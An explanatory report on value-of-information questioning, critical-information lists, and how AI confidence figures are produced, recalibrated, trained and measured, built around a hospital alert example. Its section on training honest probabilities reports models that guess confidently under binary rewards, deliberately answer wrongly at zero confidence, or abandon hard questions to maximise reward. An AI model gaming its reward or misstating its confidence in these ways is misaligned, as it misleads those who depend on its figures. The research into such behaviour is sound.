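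The software can also identify which bad news would change a decision. In a task about blending candy, the true prices of glucose syrup and maltose are both worse for profits than the records suggest. The maltose price changes the best blend, but the glucose price doesn't, so its regret is zero once the other facts are known. Similarly, a hospital director might learn that a shutdown will be more expensive than expected and still be right to order it.

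The four models Tang and colleagues tested were much better at planning than at asking. When they received every fact at the start, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 5% to 28% of the tasks. When they had to ask, the share rose to 58% to 98%. The three models that asked questions regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins before their first plan. This small preference for relevant facts disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

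With only 43 tasks and one run of each, the exact gap between relevant facts and twins is uncertain, but the drop in workable plans is too large to be due to chance. The test was stricter than a real briefing in one respect, because the operator answered only questions about a specific object and gave no information when asked "any other constraints?" A hospital director who asks a technician "Is there anything else I should know?" may well get a useful reply.

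Ask2Decide also shows that the value of a fact depends on what else is known. In the task with two vehicles, a 25-minute limit on rides did not change the best plan by itself, but did once the other facts were known. The same can happen in the director's decision. Suppose two independent checks could each lower the probability from 0.87 to 0.82. Neither would change the decision alone, so a system that evaluates questions one at a time would discard both. But if both came back negative, the probability would be about 0.76, and the director should stay connected.

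#### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Some questions make sense only after an earlier one has been answered. For example, a technician who finds that the alert came from a contractor's account can then ask whether the contractor is testing the network tonight. Levy, Yehudai and colleagues use the term vertical proactivity for asking such questions in *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026). Horizontal proactivity means seeking unrequested information that the situation already points to, such as the name of the account.

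To measure both, they used a need graph, which maps the facts a task requires and shows which must come first. They took these graphs from existing sets of questions that take several steps to answer. They then trained a small model by comparing different questions at the same point in a search and rewarding the one that led to more of the required evidence. On the question set with the longest chains of steps, the trained model found 90% of the required evidence, while the same model without this training found 78% after asking the same number of questions. On the other two sets, the gains were 7 and 5 percentage points.

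The trained model also did better at customer service, which it had not been trained on. In one retail task, a simulated customer wanted to change the size of a pair of boots but could not remember the order number or email address. The untrained model asked for those details 16 times and never changed the size. The trained model used the customer's name and postcode to find the account, then found the order and the right size. Across 25 retail tasks, the success rate rose from 12–13% to 32–34%.

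Learning when to stop was harder for the model. In development tests, once it had everything it needed, the trained model stopped only 43% of the time on one question set and 55% on another, compared with about 15% for the untrained version. The additional evidence brought no detectable improvement in the final answers. Levy and colleagues measured whether the model found facts that the task's creators considered necessary, which is not quite the same as finding facts that would change a decision. For the hospital, the study is good evidence that a model can learn to trace the alert to the contractor, but it doesn't show that the model could pick out which trail was worth the director's time.

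#### Deciding, asking or deferring

A medical experiment suggests that answers to a system's questions can make it more willing to decide without making it more accurate. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic patients, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence revealed, for a total of 200 situations. In each situation, the models had to diagnose the patient, ask for one more piece of evidence, or hand the case to a clinician, without being told how much evidence remained. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. One model, Qwen, asked for more evidence in half of the cases where it already had all of it.

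Yang and Wu then compared the questions Qwen chose with questions picked at random from the same patient's file. Qwen made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after an answer to its own question and in 57% after an answer to a random one. It made a correct diagnosis in 44% of cases after its own questions and 38% after random ones, a smaller difference that could easily be chance. Of the diagnoses it made, 65% were correct after its own questions and 67% after random ones.

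When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 32 wrong diagnoses and 105 correct ones. When it could also ask or defer, 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses became correct or went to a clinician, but it no longer made 43 of the 105 correct ones, mostly with no detectable gain in safety. The patients were synthetic, and nobody had established when asking was the right action, so the study can't show which model behaved best. The results are still a reason to check whether a briefing system's questions lead to better decisions or only to quicker approvals.

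The choice of model affects which questions seem valuable. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, asked 11 models whether pieces of information were worth pursuing for a given purpose. Most correlations between the models' judgments were between 0.20 and 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The purposes were debate topics with no particular decision attached. The hospital calculation has a firmer basis because it is tied to a specific decision, and a system that only asks a model whether something is worth knowing loses that advantage.

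### Standing lists of questions

Organizations listed important questions long before software could calculate each question's value. US commanders have "critical information requirements", the information they have identified as critical to making timely decisions. These requirements cover the enemy, the surroundings and the commander's own forces. *Commander's Critical Information Requirements* (Bolton and Prescott, 2024) recommends first listing the decisions a commander is likely to face, then the information each one needs, and putting the result into an "if, and, then" table. A hospital's version might read, "If the maintenance log does not explain the alert, and the wards have printed records, then disconnect."

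Bolton and Prescott also complain that staffs confuse these requirements with events the commander merely wants to hear about. A serious accident may call for an immediate phone call without affecting any decision the commander has to make. This is the military equivalent of the question about the traffic's country of origin. The method is close to a value-of-information calculation without the numbers. That makes it easier to use, but staffs can't use it to rank two requirements when there is time for only one.

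Lists also become outdated. Salerno (2025), in *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making*, describes an exercise in which the US 1st Armored Division planned to advance quickly across two rivers. After the division made a slow crossing, the enemy set up strong air defences and the division switched to a more gradual approach. The division did not change its list of information about its own forces until a review halfway through the exercise, after it had crossed both rivers. Salerno writes that this left a blind spot in planning, including about the refuelling points that the division's helicopters now depended on.

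Joint Staff J7's *Commander’s Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020) raises the broader objection that many decisions at senior levels are hard to predict, so a list tied only to expected decisions can be too narrow. It recommends that commanders also seek information that improves their general understanding, and that they review the list regularly. This is sensible, but "general understanding" could justify almost any question, and a hospital director with a few minutes has to be stricter about which questions to ask than a general planning months ahead.

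Surgical teams use a different kind of list, the World Health Organization's checklist, which makes them pause before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before anyone leaves the operating room. WHO's *Patient safety* (2014) reports a study of almost 7,700 patients in eight hospitals, in which major complications fell from 11% to 7% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals adopted the checklist. Other changes at the hospitals could have contributed, but a randomized trial in Norway also found fewer complications. When Ontario made the checklist mandatory, a study found no reduction in deaths or complications. WHO objects that the study lasted only three months and did not establish how often teams really used the list.

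That second objection is strong, because records of checklist use can be very unreliable. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' records. According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the items, but the video showed 47%. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on similar findings from Belgium, Turley and Brindle (2026) discuss how checklist use can decline into habit. A hospital director could likewise ask a list of network questions and hear "yes" to each without anyone having checked.

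One advantage of a fixed list over a calculation for the case at hand is that it can include a question because the answer once mattered somewhere else. "Is anyone testing the network tonight?" takes ten seconds to ask, and a hospital could add it after reading about another hospital's mistake, even if its own director had never thought of it. But WHO warns that each addition makes a checklist harder to use, so a hospital can't simply list every question.

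### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation requires estimates of the harm from each mistake, which are open to all the disputes described earlier. It also depends on how reliable each answer would be. In the maintenance example, the 90% and 20% figures would have to come from past alerts, and few hospitals have enough of those. If the check wrongly supported an intrusion in 60% of false alarms instead of 20%, the value of the question would fall from 1.64 to about 0.6. The question would still be worth asking if the answer were immediate, but perhaps not if it took half an hour.

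Even free information can hurt. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that, under a wide range of conditions, rational decision-makers should expect to do at least as well by gathering information first, but that this guarantee can fail when the situation depends on what they do. For example, an intruder who notices technicians searching the network might start destroying files sooner. The search would then change the danger it is meant to measure, and the simple calculation would overstate the search's value.

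The most serious problem arises when the model leaves out a possibility. Suppose the system considers only two explanations for the alert, an intruder and scheduled maintenance. Like the director's record in the earlier example, this list omits the contractor's security test. The system would give a question about contractors a value of zero, because neither "yes" nor "no" would change any probability in the model. It would therefore rate the question as no more useful than the one about the traffic's origin, even though asking it could prevent a needless shutdown.

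This is a known difficulty in economic theory. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) discusses a result that standard models, which start from a complete list of possible situations, cannot consistently represent someone who is unaware of one of them. *Partial Awareness* (2018) describes a decision-maker who knows that two things must differ but cannot say how, and therefore values them equally. A system could likewise set aside a 5% probability for "some other cause", but that would not help it choose whether to ask about contractors, a faulty sensor or a new piece of medical equipment.

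A system can partly make up for this by asking people to add to its list of explanations before it ranks the questions. It is hard to estimate in advance how useful the answer to "What else could set off this alarm?" will be, and the operators in Ask2Decide would have refused to answer it, but a technician who knew about the contractor could answer immediately.

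## How a system arrives at a confidence figure

The hospital's security system could have produced its figure of 0.87 in several ways. A program might have calculated it from the pattern of network traffic, or a language model might have written "87%" when asked about its own answer. The director would see the same number either way, but the source affects how the figure is likely to go wrong and how to correct it.

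### The main sources

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "intrusion" and "false alarm". It takes in measurements, such as the number of failed logins and the amount of data leaving the network, and combines them into a raw score, z. A standard formula then converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula turns a score of 0 into 0.50 and a score of 1.90 into 0.87. Calculating each figure takes almost no extra computation because the classifier produces the score anyway, but training the classifier requires a collection of past alarms with known causes. The formula ensures that the result lies between 0 and 1, but not that it matches observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that a large image classifier was more accurate than an older, smaller one but also more overconfident.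 One likely reason is that once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the model a question and its own answer, followed by the prompt "How confident are you that the proposed answer is correct?" The model replies with a number from 0 to 100. This method requires only one short extra reply and works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text. However, the number may have little to do with the evidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models asked this way give near-maximum figures more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

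A related method uses the probabilities that a language model calculates for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software prompts the model to classify the answer as true or false, and takes the probability of the token "true" as the confidence figure. This also takes little computation, but it only works if the model's supplier makes the token probabilities available.

A confidence figure can also come from agreement among repeated answers. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) describes the basic version, in which the model answers the same question many times and the figure is the share of answers that match. If 17 of 20 analyses of the hospital's alarm attribute it to an intruder, the figure is 0.85. This takes a lot of computation, since it requires 20 full analyses, and it can't detect a mistake that all 20 share. If the case file doesn't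 mention the contractor who is testing the network, every analysis may attribute the alarm to an intruder, and the figure will be 1.00.

A probe uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Developers record the activations for many past answers, note which answers were right, and fit a simple formula that predicts correctness from the activations. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared common methods and found that probes offered a good balance between quality and the computing power they needed. The main obstacle to using probes is getting access to the activations. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) evaluated 27 confidence methods for medical consultations, 16 of which needed token probabilities or other internal data and so worked only with open models. A hospital that buys a commercial product would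 probably have to rely on the supplier to build the probe.

### Recalibration with temperature scaling

Recalibration uses a record of past outcomes to adjust stated probabilities so that they match observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues found that a simple method, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. It converts the probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts the result back to a probability. For a classifier like the hospital's, the log-odds are the raw score z.

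In the earlier example of an overconfident system, only 75% of the claims stated at 0.87 were true. A value of T = 1.73 makes the correction:

1. The log-odds of 0.87 are ln(0.87 / 0.13) = 1.90.
2. Dividing by T gives 1.90 / 1.73 = 1.10.
3. Converting back gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1.10)) = 0.75.

The recalibrated figure is below the director's threshold of 0.80, so the director should stay connected. With this T, the original figure would have to be above about 0.92 to justify disconnecting.

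Software finds T by searching for the value that makes the adjusted probabilities best fit past outcomes in cases left out of training. A real record contains many different stated probabilities, so T is a compromise among them. T is also only as reliable as the record, and a difference of two reports can be enough to reverse the decision. If 15 of 20 reports at 0.87 were true, T would be 1.73 and the director should not disconnect. If 17 were true, T would be about 1.1, the adjusted figure would be 0.85, and the director should disconnect.

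Temperature scaling can't change how a system ranks its cases. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves this from the fact that the temperature, T, rescales all log-odds by the same factor. Suppose the system assigns a confidence of 0.93 to a false alarm and 0.85 to a real intrusion. With T = 1.73, these become 0.82 and 0.73. A director using the adjusted figures would disconnect for the false alarm but not for the real intrusion.

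The same limit appears in practice. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) applied different temperatures to two language models' yes-or-no answers to questions about cause and effect. A higher temperature improved calibration for one model, Gemma-31B, but changing the temperature hardly affected discrimination for either model and corrected no wrong answers.

A single T also applies the same correction to every case. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, it can't correct a system whose calibration differs from one subject to another, such as one that is overconfident about malware but underconfident about stolen passwords. It can also only move figures toward 0.5 or away from it. With T = 1.73, a stated 0.30 rises to 0.38, which increases the error if only 20% of such claims are true. An older method, Platt scaling, multiplies the score by one constant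 and adds another, so it can lower every figure. It still keeps the figures in the same order as long as the multiplier is positive.

Both methods assume that new cases resemble those in the record. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that calibration often gets worse under distribution shift, when the cases a system now handles differ from those it was tested on. If the hospital replaces its network equipment, the old T may no longer apply.

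### Training a model to state honest probabilities

Developers can also train a model to state better figures instead of correcting them afterward. Many language models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earns the most reward. When answers are checkable, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this encourages confident guessing. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a mistake. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining, and sounding certain does not reduce the reward.

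*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests comparing finished models often create the same incentive. It recommends telling the model the penalty for an error. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above L / (1 + L). For L = 4, this is 0.80, the same as the director's threshold.

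A penalty like this encourages a model to abstain at one particular threshold. To encourage accurate probabilities across the whole scale, developers use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a model that states the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If the true probability is p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

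p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is lowest when q = p. For a claim with a 75% chance of being true, the expected penalty is 0.188 for stating 0.75, 0.202 for stating 0.87, and 0.25 for stating 1.

Damani and colleagues subtracted this penalty from the usual reward for correctness. If a model states the true probability p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is still highest for the answer most likely to be right. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the right answer would often be uncertain.

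With the ordinary reward, the model's calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and the share of correct answers) was 0.37. With the new reward it was 0.03, and accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.1%. Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the training. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the average error was 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 with the ordinary one. An error of 0.21 is still three times the 0.07 margin between the director's 0.87 and the threshold.

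The balance between the two parts of the reward matters because a model rewarded only on the Brier score can earn the maximum by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the Brier score alone in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

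Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty changes the expected reward for an honest attempt to p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model then earns more reward by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, this change cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to under 10% on hard ones. With the original weight, accuracy was about the same as without any penalty. A supplier's claim of excellent calibration is therefore not enough unless it comes with the system's accuracy on difficult cases.

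Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models generally erred in the intended direction. A hospital might prefer a system that errs towards underconfidence, because needless shutdowns are the worse mistake there. But a supplier with many customers can't know all their thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by averaging the rewards for answering or abstaining over every threshold from 0 to 1, which gives the same formula that Damani and colleagues used.

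*ConfTuner* (2025) applies a proper scoring rule without reinforcement learning. It trains a model directly on a version of the Brier score, by adjusting the probabilities the model gives to the possible confidence figures.

### One step or the whole task

A security system may investigate an alarm as an agent, taking many steps on its own, such as opening logs and examining machines, before it reports a conclusion. Its confidence figure could then be the probability that the latest step was right or that the whole investigation will succeed. These can be very different. For example, checking the maintenance log may be a sensible step in an investigation that fails because it never considers the contractor.

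Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps gives the probability for the whole task only if the steps fail independently. Twelve independent steps at 0.98 each would give 0.78. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of two steps that depend on the same coin flip. Each succeeds half the time, so a figure of 0.5 for each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying them gives 0.25. But the steps succeed together half the time if both need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. In the hospital, a server with the wrong time could spoil several log searches at once.

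*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) divides the claim that an agent completed its task into smaller claims, attaches evidence from the agent's record to each one, and multiplies their probabilities. This breakdown could show the director which part of an investigation is weakest. But if the smaller claims depend on one another, the final figure can be wrong unless the system estimates each probability assuming the previous claims are true.

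The alternative is to predict the final outcome directly. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a language model reads the record of a customer-service agent and answers "TRUE" or "FALSE" to whether the agent succeeded. The confidence figure is the probability of "TRUE". Under the model's instructions, partial completion and skipped confirmations count as failures. A looser definition of success would produce a higher figure for the same record, so the director would need to know which definition the system uses.

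#### Training on the final outcome

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) argues that judging single steps is often impossible because many good routes may lead to the same goal. Hathidara trained an agent to state, after every action, the probability that the whole task would succeed. Each step received a Brier reward based on the final outcome. The agent was again a version of Qwen2.5-7B, and it operated in three text-based environments, including one for household tasks and one for online shopping.

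In the first tests, on recorded attempts, discrimination rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Long attempts usually fail, which explains some of this rise. A formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86 and beat the trained agent in two of the three environments.

Hathidara then trained the agent as it carried out household tasks, and looked separately at the first three steps, where the length of the attempt does not help predict success. Discrimination at those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. Across all steps, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but much of that improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8%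 and 16%.

The agent became better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same household task. In a text-game environment, the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones improved somewhat in the early steps. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish the probability that a particular answer is right from how often the model would answer the question correctly. If an agent finds the true cause of this type of alarm in 70 of 100 attempts, a figure of 0.70 describes its ability accurately, but the director can't tell from that figure whether tonight's investigation went wrong.

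#### A separate model of the agent's record

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate model to estimate its probability of success. HTC summarizes the token probabilities from every step of an attempt in 48 measurements, including how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, its values at the start and end, and the number of steps. The model is a simple formula, trained on past attempts, that weights these measurements and combines them into the estimate.

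Once trained, HTC takes very little computing, but it needs token probabilities and a set of marked attempts. Zhang, Xiong and Wu kept the formula simple because such sets are expensive to build. With 100 to 400 examples, the formula was more accurate and more stable than the neural networks they tried. They also tested HTC on much harder questions, including graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam.

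| Method | GPQA: calibration error | GPQA: discrimination | Last Exam: calibration error | Last Exam: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities from the last step | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| HTC, using only the most useful measurements | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

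On GPQA, temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error but left discrimination about the same, while HTC improved both. On Humanity's Last Exam, temperature scaling helped much less, probably because the agent was usually wrong and no value of T can bring a figure above 0.5 down below 0.5. HTC's error there was very low, at 0.031, but it discriminated only slightly better than the stated percentage because it had mostly learned that success on this exam was unlikely. The 0.031 is also somewhat uncertain, because another language model marked the answers and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time.

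A hospital with few past investigations might use a model trained elsewhere. This worked well between similar tasks. HTC trained on simple factual questions had a calibration error of 0.070 on questions that combined several facts, compared with 0.082 when it was trained on those questions. On GPQA, however, the version trained elsewhere had an error of 0.304, three times that of the version trained on GPQA. Training on seven sets of tasks together gave an error of 0.118 on an eighth, a test of general assistants called GAIA, compared with 0.142 for a version trained on GAIA itself, although the GAIA-trained version had better discrimination (0.686 against 0.647).

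#### Probes for agents

HTC uses only the probabilities of the tokens an agent writes. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tests whether the agent's activations contain more information about success than these probabilities do. Its Action Representation Probe takes the activations at the end of each action, averages them over the attempt, reduces them to 64 numbers and fits a simple formula to predict success. A second method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how much the activations change from one stage to the next.

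Mammen and colleagues compared these methods with HTC on three small coding models and three kinds of task that a program could mark. The Action Representation Probe had better discrimination than HTC in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. With the largest model, for instance, it scored 0.84 on database tasks, against 0.74 for HTC. Latent Trajectory Dynamics beat HTC in five of the nine. They estimate that the Action Representation Probe adds less than 0.05 milliseconds to each action, so it could warn of a likely failure before the agent acts.

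The probes had no such clear lead in calibration error. In one of the nine combinations, recalibrated token probabilities had an error of only 0.002 because they gave nearly every attempt the average success rate of about 36%, but their discrimination was 0.52, close to chance. The Action Representation Probe had a higher error, 0.040, but its discrimination was 0.78, which would make it far more useful for deciding which attempts a person should check.

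## How calibration is measured

To judge a confidence figure like the director's 0.87, someone has to compare the system's past figures with what turned out to be true. Suppose the hospital has a record of 200 past alerts, that technicians later established the cause of each one, and that the system used only three confidence figures.

| Stated probability | Alerts | Real intrusions | Share real | Error in the figure |
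|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 68 | 0.85 | 0.10 too high |
| 0.85 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.10 too high |
| 0.65 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.05 too low |

The standard measures need only the confidence figure for each case and whether the claim was correct (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). The simplest measure subtracts the share of correct claims from the average confidence figure. The hospital's system had an average figure of 0.83, and 155 of its 200 alerts were real, a share of 0.775, so it was overconfident by 0.055 on average. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this signed gap for language models because it distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. But the gap is an average, so it can't show that the system was underconfident when its confidence figure was 0.65.

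### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of claims that were true on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated system has all its points on the diagonal. The hospital's record gives two points below the diagonal, at (0.95, 0.85) and (0.85, 0.75), where the system was overconfident, and one slightly above it, at (0.65, 0.70). The director therefore can't correct all three figures by moving them in the same direction. Using temperature scaling to reduce the overconfidence would pull all three toward 0.5 and make the lowest one less accurate.

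Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace these diagrams to early weather-forecasting tables like the one from 1920 described earlier. Most systems produce many figures, such as 0.83, 0.86 and 0.87, with only a few cases at each. Analysts usually sort the figures into bins, such as 0.80 to 0.90, and plot one point per bin, so the shape of the diagram depends on where they put the boundaries.

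*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) describes a method that uses the data to determine the bins instead, so anyone who repeats the analysis gets the same diagram. The method merges neighbouring figures whenever the higher figure has the lower share of true claims. In the hospital's record, the shares rise with the figures, so nothing merges. If 48 of the 60 alerts at 0.65 had been real, their share would have been 0.80, above the 0.75 for alerts at 0.85, and the method would have merged the two groups into one with a share of 93/120, or 0.775. The method assumes that a higher figure never means a lower chance of being right, so it would produce a flat line for a system that ranked its alerts backwards.

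Calibration can also be measured without bins. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes plots that sort the cases by confidence figure and keep a running total of predicted minus observed outcomes. For the 60 alerts at 0.65, the predicted number of intrusions is 39 and the actual number was 42, so the total falls to −3. It then rises to +3 after the alerts at 0.85 and to +11 after those at 0.95. The line climbs wherever the system is overconfident. The paper notes that such plots also come with a statistical test of whether the system could be perfectly calibrated.

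### Expected calibration error

The most common single-number summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It takes the gap between the average figure and the share of true claims in each group, ignores whether the gap is positive or negative, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. For the hospital's record:

ECE = (80/200) × 0.10 + (60/200) × 0.10 + (60/200) × 0.05 = 0.085

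Now suppose an analyst uses wider bins, so that 0.65 and 0.85 fall into the same one. This bin has 120 alerts with an average figure of 0.75, and 87 of them, or 0.725, were real. Its gap is only 0.025, because overconfidence at 0.85 partly cancels underconfidence at 0.65. The ECE is now

(80/200) × 0.10 + (120/200) × 0.025 = 0.055

The system hasn't changed, but its reported error has fallen by about a third. A supplier who sees the data first can therefore choose bins that lower the reported error.

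Narrow bins cause the opposite problem. Even if the hospital's three figures were exactly right, the shares observed in 200 alerts would differ from them by chance, and the ECE would average about 0.03. If the figures varied enough to fill 20 bins of ten alerts each, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.09, slightly more than the miscalibrated system's 0.085. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of cases and bins used to calculate it.

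*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example in which a tiny change in predictions greatly changes the expected calibration error (ECE). In a hospital version of this example, two types of alarm are equally common, one always real and the other always false. A system that assigns both types a 0.50 probability of being real has an ECE of zero. If it assigns 0.501 to the real alarms and 0.499 to the false ones, the ECE rises to 0.499. If the predictions are grouped into bins of equal width, the result depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. An even number puts a boundary at 0.50 and separates the two types, giving an error of almost one half, while an odd number puts them in the same bin and gives zero.

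### Smoothing instead of bins

Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with a moving average. At each point on the confidence scale, they average the differences between outcomes and confidence figures, giving more weight to cases whose figures are close to that point. They then combine the sizes of these averages, giving more weight to parts of the scale with more cases. With this method, a small change in the figures changes the result only slightly.

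The analyst still has to decide how far the averaging should reach. For the hospital's record, a very narrow reach gives an error of 0.085, the same as with three separate groups. A very wide reach gives 0.055, because all the errors in opposite directions cancel. Błasiok and Nakkiran remove the choice by setting the reach equal to the calibration error it produces, and a computer can find this value by trial. The hospital's smoothed error is about 0.077 with this method. In one of Błasiok and Nakkiran's examples, the same data gave an error of 0.161 with 15 bins and 0.138 with smoothing.

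If the smoothed error is small, small changes to the figures would make them perfectly calibrated. Anyone comparing suppliers should still check which formula each one used. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that another measure, also called "smooth ECE", uses a fixed reach of 0.01 and has worse mathematical properties.

### The Brier score and its parts

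The Brier score, introduced earlier as a training penalty, can also measure a whole record without bins, and a lower score is better. At 0.95 confidence, each real intrusion adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and each false alarm adds (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. The penalties for all 200 alerts add up to 35.6, so the score is 35.6/200 = 0.178.

The score combines three things, which a standard formula separates:

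Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each confidence figure and the share of alerts given that figure that were real. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each of those shares and the base rate, which is the share of all alerts that were real. It is higher when the figures sort alerts into groups with very different chances of being real. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for any system facing these alerts.

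- Reliability = 0.4 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.05² = 0.0078
- Resolution = 0.4 × 0.075² + 0.3 × 0.025² + 0.3 × 0.075² = 0.0041
- Uncertainty = 0.775 × 0.225 = 0.1744

A system that assigns the base rate, 0.775, to every alert is perfectly calibrated on this record, so its reliability term is zero. Its resolution is also zero, because it assigns them all the same probability, and its Brier score is 0.1744. That score is lower, and therefore better, than that of the hospital's system, whose miscalibration adds more to the score than its weak discrimination subtracts. The constant figure is still useless for telling one alert from another.

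The hospital's system is also weak on the usual measure of discrimination, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher figure than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It scores 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Recalibration could lower the Brier score to about 0.170 by removing the reliability term, but it would not add resolution. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) explains that if a system discards useful information when calculating its figure, it can recover that information only by changing the calculation.

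The formula is exact here because all cases in a group have the same figure. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that when an analyst bins a wide range of figures, the three parts add up to the score of a simplified system that gives only the bin averages. If every case has its own figure and the analyst uses no bins, the split is uninformative because reliability equals the whole Brier score.

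Brier scores from different settings are hard to compare. Hoessly (2025) simulated several groups of patients with known risks in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. Perfect predictions typically scored 0.168 in one group, while predictions that were ten percentage points too high scored 0.064 in another, because most of that group's outcomes were easier to predict. A low score therefore doesn't prove good calibration. If only 1% of alarms are real, a system that always states 0.01 scores about 0.01 without examining any alarms.

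### Why honesty needs a proper scoring rule

Unlike calibration error, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, half of all cases have a 90% chance of being positive, and the other half have a 10% chance. One forecaster states 0.9 or 0.1 as appropriate, and another always states 0.5. Both are perfectly calibrated, so calibration error can't distinguish them. The first has an expected Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.25. The difference of 0.16 is the value of the information that the second forecaster withheld.

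On a finite record, the less informative forecaster can have the lower calibration error. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider cases whose true probabilities are spread between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who states each probability exactly will almost never use the same figure twice. Each figure then has only one case, so its share of true claims is 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least one third. A forecaster who always states 0.5 gets an ECE close to zero. Binning would reduce the honest forecaster's error, but it doesn't remove the incentive to give less informative figures. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every figure with the average figure never increases the error on any record.

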